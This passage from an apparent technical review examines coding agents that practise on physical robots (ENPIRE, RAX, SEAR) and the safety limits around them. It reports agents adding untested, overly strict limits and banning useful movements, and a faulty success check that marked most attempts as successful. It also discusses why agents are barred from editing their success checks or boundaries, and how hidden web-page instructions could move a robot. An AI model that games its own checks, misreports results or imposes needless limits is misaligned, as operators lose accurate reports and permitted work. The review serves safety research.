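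Practising a wider range of tasks can also raise the damage per hour, because each new task starts at a lower success rate. Suppose a robot spends 90% of its attempts on familiar tasks with a 1% failure rate and 10% on new ones with a 40% failure rate. The new tasks then cause about four fifths of all failures. Practising weaker tasks more often increases the effect. If a robot succeeds 90% of the time at one task and 40% at another, practising both equally gives a 35% failure rate. The weighting that Fang and colleagues use is probably the right choice for learning, but it would raise this rate to 53%.

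Practice with one object can improve how a robot handles others. Humanoid's robot practised handing over only water bottles, yet afterwards it delivered 40% more snack cans per hour and 13% more soft bags. When skills transfer like this, a laboratory doesn't have to practise with every object, so the number of tasks can grow faster than the hours of wear. The smaller gain on bags suggests that transfer weakens as objects become less alike, although the starting policy already handled bags well.

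The available evidence therefore supports pretraining as a way to avoid wild early movements, but gives no reason to expect fewer breakages over a robot's life. Fleet operators could measure breakages directly, but this would take a long time. If one starting policy broke a part every 500 hours and another every 1,000, they would need about 23,000 robot-hours with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing force stops would be faster. If one policy triggered a stop every hour and the other every two hours, about 45 hours with each would be enough, provided that the stops occurred independently and both robots used the same threshold.

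## Coding agents that run their own robot experiments

A VLA that practises on a robot outputs commands in a fixed format, such as 30 sets of joint angles a second, so software can check every number. A coding agent, by contrast, can write code that moves an arm, rewrite the code that trains a policy, and choose the next experiment. This lets a laboratory run more experiments with fewer people, but those people know less about what the robot will do next.

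### When one action is a whole program

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) describes the agent's loop as

aₜ = π(I, o₀…oₜ, c₀…cₜ), sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

where I is the user's instruction, o stands for camera images, c for text from the agent's tools, and s for the state of the robot and its surroundings. In ordinary reinforcement learning, aₜ lasts a fraction of a second. Here it is a program, and T covers everything that happens while the program runs. A single program might press a plug into its socket a thousand times, or set a policy's random noise ten times too high before a night of training. Nobody can list every harmful program in advance, so limits work best when they apply to each motor command as the program issues it.

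The text in c can include emails and web pages, so an instruction hidden on a web page could end up moving the robot.

Language models also take seconds to respond, which is a problem if the agent chooses each movement itself. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a test called RT-Safe, which compared a simulated world that paused until the model responded with one that kept moving. Agents completed over 90% of tasks in both, but collided 12.3 times as often in the moving world. The share of tasks they finished without a safety event fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. A finished program reacts much faster, but it can handle only the situations its code covers.

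### ENPIRE freezes its checks before practice

ENPIRE, the system whose agents wrote the graphics-card reset, is a June 2026 project from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and Berkeley. Each of its eight stations has two arms, a computer and its own coding agent. Xiao and colleagues divide the work into two stages.

In the first stage, the agents build safety boundaries, a success check and a reset for each task, and people give feedback on the results. The boundaries restrict the robot's joint positions and movements. For the success check, people record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts, and an agent writes software to tell them apart. When an agent wrote the check for a fastened zip tie, it could study its errors on the test recordings but couldn't train on them or change the scoring.

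The team then freezes all three as interfaces that the agents can call but not edit. The agents' goal in the second stage is to maximise the success rate, so an agent that could edit the success check could raise its score without improving the policy, and one that could edit the boundaries might gain by loosening them. If the robot crosses a boundary, the attempt counts as a failure and the reset begins.

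In the second stage, the agents work without people. Each one reads research papers, forms a hypothesis, changes the training code and tests the result on its robot. The agents share their code through Git, a version-control system, and copy ideas that worked at other stations. They run commands without asking permission and have unrestricted internet access, but requests to move the hardware go through a small local server.

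To insert pins into 4 mm holes, the agents tried imitation, reinforcement learning and combinations of the two. Keeping reinforcement learning close to demonstrated behaviour raised the team's average best success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Later refinements, such as a different batch size, added about one point each. Testing even a small refinement uses robot time, so a laboratory worried about wear could stop the search once the gains become small.

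The agents reached a 99% success rate on tasks that included pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting pins and cutting zip ties, but the robot may retry up to eight times before a trial counts as a failure. A robot that succeeded in only 40% of attempts would still complete 99% of trials if the attempts were independent, with an average of about 1.5 failed attempts per trial. Real retries aren't independent, because the policy can respond to what went wrong, but a 99% success rate could still include many hard contacts.

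More robots made the research faster but less efficient. The last two columns below multiply the time by the number of stations.

| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight | Station-hours with one | Station-hours with eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the T-shaped block | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 5 | 16 |
| Inserting pins | Over 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | Over 1.5 | About 5 |

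Wear probably rose less than station time, because each robot in the larger fleet spent more of its time idle while its agent read the other agents' work. All three coding agents the team compared learned to push the block in a simulator, but only one succeeded on the real robot.

Freezing the boundaries stops an agent from weakening them, but it also preserves any mistakes. If an agent drew a boundary 2 cm too low and nobody noticed, that boundary would apply at all eight stations. Position limits also wouldn't stop an agent from choosing a training method that makes the motors reverse constantly. Xiao and colleagues measure success, time and computing cost, so their results can't show how often the boundaries prevented damage.

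### RAX separates the agent from the controllers

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAX, a system from October 2026. The agent first performs a task step by step, then writes a program that can repeat the task without the agent. It doesn't train a policy. The team used RAX on a Franka arm and on the Rainbow RB-Y1, a wheeled robot with two arms and a torso that can bend down.

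The agent works in an isolated container and can access the robot only through a set of tools. The robot's drivers, controllers and safeguards run outside the container, where the agent can't modify them. The motors respond only after a human operator has armed the robot, and disarming the robot stops it immediately.

Before each movement, the software checks the command against the workspace boundary, the joint limits and possible collisions between parts of the robot. On the RB-Y1 it also checks the load on the joints. If a command fails a check, the robot doesn't move, and the software reports which limit the command would have broken so the agent can try another route. The same checks apply to the agent's finished programs, because those programs call the same tools.

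These programs increase the share of time the robot is active. The first time the agent opened an air fryer, put a banana inside and closed it, it spent 72 minutes computing and 3 minutes operating the robot, so the robot was active for about 4% of the run. The finished program did the same job with 18 seconds of computing and two and a half minutes of robot time, which raised the share to about 89%. A laboratory that estimated wear from the first slow hours would greatly underestimate later wear.

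### Three incidents with RAX

The first collision happened while the RB-Y1 was tidying a corner of the laboratory. The agent had planned a turn in place without checking the space around the robot, and the rear of the base swung into a cabinet and pushed it. From then on, the agent checked the whole area that the base would sweep during each movement.

It is easy to misjudge how much room a robot needs to turn. Suppose a base is 70 cm long and 50 cm wide and turns about its centre. Its rear edge is 35 cm from the centre, but its corners are √(35² + 25²) = 43 cm away. A cabinet 38 cm behind the centre leaves a 3 cm gap while the robot stands still, but a corner hits it during the turn. RAX's command checks couldn't detect this because they had no model of the furniture. The agent could preview a movement, but only on a model of the robot by itself. The robot's only view of the room came from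 a camera on its head.

In the second incident, the RB-Y1 tried to lift a bucket while squatting, which overloaded a wrist and stopped the robot. The operator told the agent to make the robot stand up before lifting, and the agent saved this as a rule in its bucket-lifting program.

This failure happened even though the RB-Y1's software checked joint loads. Huang and colleagues don't explain why, but the software probably modelled the robot alone and left out the weight of the bucket. The load also depends on the robot's posture. A 3 kg bucket puts about 6 newton-metres on a wrist joint if it hangs 20 cm to one side of the joint's axis, but only about 1.5 if it hangs 5 cm away. A load check therefore needs an estimate of the weight and position of whatever the robot is holding.

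The third incident ended the Franka's second run with the air fryer. The arm took an unusual posture, its elbow hit a camera beside the table, and a safety stop halted the robot. The path checks covered the workspace and the table but evidently not the camera. Afterwards, the agent used only ordinary arm postures and added no-go zones around the cameras. When someone later placed a banana in front of the same camera, the agent calculated that the forearm would pass within about 1 cm of it and asked the operator to move the banana.

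This collision could easily have led to others. It shifted two cameras, and the software kept reporting the old position of the camera the elbow had hit, so the robot would have reached for objects in the wrong places. The agent corrected that camera's position by matching its images with earlier ones, and stopped using the other camera because it had moved too far. A laboratory should recheck its cameras after any collision, even if nothing looks broken.

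There were smaller mishaps too. The agent dragged a board across the table while trying to pull out a jammed peg, and the operator taped the board down. The robot's hand swept through a tower of wooden blocks during a sideways grasp the user had requested. Some of these events don't show up in success rates. For example, the robot completed all six parts of the tidying task in the trial in which it hit the cabinet.

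### Wear and lost objects in SEAR

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the other detailed record of agents practising on hardware. Language models had up to 12 hours per task to write and improve programs for two robot arms. The tasks included stacking cubes, turning cups upright and spelling "SEAR" with lettered blocks.

Practice wore through some of the gripper pads. Agents also lost objects. One program, written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, pushed three of the letter blocks it needed off the table: the S in hour four, the E in hour six and the R in hour nine. The agent recorded that the S and E were gone, but still spent 62 of its 101 attempts and the last seven and a half hours on a word it could no longer spell. Checking that every required block was on the table would have prevented this useless arm movement.

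In another run, the agent knocked a cup off the table and made its next 169 attempts with the remaining two cups. Practice then ended early after ten successes in a row, on an easier task than the original.

*SEAR*'s built-in checks enforce joint limits, a workspace for each arm, a 25 cm exclusion zone around the other arm's base and a speed limit near the table. Like RAX's checks, they don't model the objects on the table.

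Detailed records like these are rare. Dong and colleagues find that most safety research on robot agents tests whether a model recognises or refuses a hazard, and that little of it measures physical damage.

### Who may change the limits

| | ENPIRE | RAX |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Agents, with human feedback | The engineers who connect the robot to the system |
| Who may change them during practice | Nobody | Not the agent, though it can add stricter rules to its own programs |
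| What happens at a limit | The attempt fails and the robot resets | The software refuses the command and names the limit |
| What people do during practice | Nothing, according to the design | Arm the robot, reset scenes, give advice and deal with faults |

ENPIRE's boundaries can fit the task closely, because the agents build them for one task at a time. RAX's general limits are easier to trust, since the agent doesn't write them, but they leave out everything specific to the room. RAX also relies much more on its operator, who supplied the solution to the overloaded wrist. An unattended ENPIRE station would have to avoid such a problem or recover from it by itself.

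*PUDA* (2026) describes a system for laboratories that automate chemistry and materials research. An agent can choose a named command and its settings, but can't rewrite the code that controls the device. The agent can also wait for a person's approval before it heats a reactor or applies a voltage. Approval suits an experiment with a few slow, risky steps, but would be impractical for a robot arm that makes thousands of small movements a day.

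The safest arrangement is probably to let agents tighten a robot's limits but not loosen them. An unnecessary restriction may make the robot fail at its task but is unlikely to make it break anything, whereas removing a necessary one may cause damage before anyone notices. A person should therefore approve any change that permits more force, more speed or a larger workspace, as well as the first version of any limits written by an agent.

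### Preventing the first collision

A robot that learns its rules from collisions needs at least one collision for each kind of hazard. That may be acceptable when a slow base nudges a cabinet, but not when the hazard is a glass door, a flight of stairs or a person.

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) argues for checks before each action because many physical actions can't be undone. Its software takes a fresh sensor reading before the base moves, shortens a straight movement to the clear distance, and blocks navigation if no immediate direction is safe. The language model can't skip or override these checks. The same approach could have prevented the cabinet collision, but only if the sensors had covered the space behind the robot and the check had included the area its corners sweep during a turn.

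Robot arms need a similar check that covers the objects around them. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) found that a coding agent usually completed its task but hit an obstacle on the way. Its proposed system checks for obstacles throughout the task, including during phases that require contact. Checking these phases is harder than checking free movement because the software must let the gripper touch a cup while keeping the elbow away from the bottle beside it.

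Dong and colleagues also cite LEASH, a system that checks the task, each action and each irreversible step against the current camera image. Without LEASH, six leading models controlling an arm caused harm in 9 to 77% of cases on tasks designed to expose unsafe behaviour. With it, four of the six caused no observed harm on the physical robot, and the checks added less than 2% to the running time. These results suggest that preventing harm needn't slow a robot much, although they cover only 13 physical tasks.

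Agents can also make their first mistakes in simulation. In *SimEX* (2026), from Amazon, an agent develops its tools in a simulator and then needs only ten minutes with the real robot to learn tasks such as folding a towel and scanning a barcode. Simulation would have exposed the wide turn into the cabinet if someone had modelled the cabinet. It would have helped less with the bucket unless the model included the bucket's weight and the wrist's strength.

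Learned rules are still useful for hazards that nobody thought to model. Few engineers would have written a rule about squatting with a bucket before the incident. The best use of such an incident is to turn it into a general check, such as including the weight of held objects in every load calculation, and to put that check where none of the agents' programs can bypass it.

### Do learned rules carry over?

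A rule that describes the cause of a collision carries over more easily than one that describes where it happened. The swept-area check should work in any room the robot can see, and on any wheeled robot if the program has that robot's dimensions. "Stand up before lifting the bucket" applies only to robots that can squat, and might be wrong for one that becomes unstable when it stands. The zones around the Franka's cameras stop working as soon as someone moves a camera.

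RAX stores the programs and rules that agents have verified in a separate collection for each robot. This prevents one robot from following rules that suit another, but a second robot may have to hit a cabinet itself before it learns to avoid one. Huang and colleagues showed that the RB-Y1 could reuse skills from earlier sessions in a longer task. They didn't test whether a safety rule from one robot prevents collisions on another.

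*SEAR* gives the best evidence on new scenes, and shows that agents can overgeneralize from one bad experience. Wang and colleagues examined 116 failed or partly successful outcomes on the real robot, and none of the tasks was physically impossible. In most cases, the program stopped because of a limit, rule or choice of movement that the agent itself had introduced, typically after a single incident.

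| Language model | Failed or partial outcomes | Stopped by the agent's own limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 34 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35 | 32 |
| GPT-6-astra | 47 | 26 |

Fable limited the arm's reach to 49 cm, but tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended it to 56 cm. It also kept a 20 cm clearance from the other arm, although the built-in check required only 12 cm. Fable had carried this clearance rule over from an earlier task without testing it, and the rule made the robot skip a cup it could have picked up.

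Agents also banned useful movements. When a step for straightening letters turned one the wrong way on its only use in practice, Fable disabled the step permanently. One failure is weak evidence, because an agent that bans every step that fails on its first use will discard a tenth of the steps that work 90% of the time. Banning a step after one failure is sensible if it caused a hard collision, since another could damage the robot, but it makes more sense to try again if the only result was a crooked letter.

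Agents can also carry mistaken beliefs from one session to the next. In one simulated run, an agent wrote a success check and saved it as reliable, and every later session inherited it. The check went on to mark 699 attempts as successful, about 91% of them incorrectly. The run scored 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs without the check scored 15.5% and 23.6%. On a real robot, a check like this could cause the arm to start its next task with the previous object still in the way.

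Changes to the hardware can also make a safety rule's assumptions false. In simulation, programs written by Opus succeeded 9% of the time after the main camera was moved, compared with 69% for a trained vision-language-action model (VLA). The programs succeeded 90% of the time under other hardware faults that left that camera in place, because they located each object again before moving. A rule such as "stay 10 cm from the edge of the table" therefore protects the robot only while its estimate of the edge's position is right.

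Agents should store each rule with the evidence for it: what happened, on which robot, with which tool and load, and how often. They can then retest the rule when the robot, tool or load changes, first in simulation and then slowly on the robot. Fable's 20 cm clearance would have been a good candidate for retesting, since the agent could have reduced it a centimetre at a time while the built-in 12 cm limit stayed in force.
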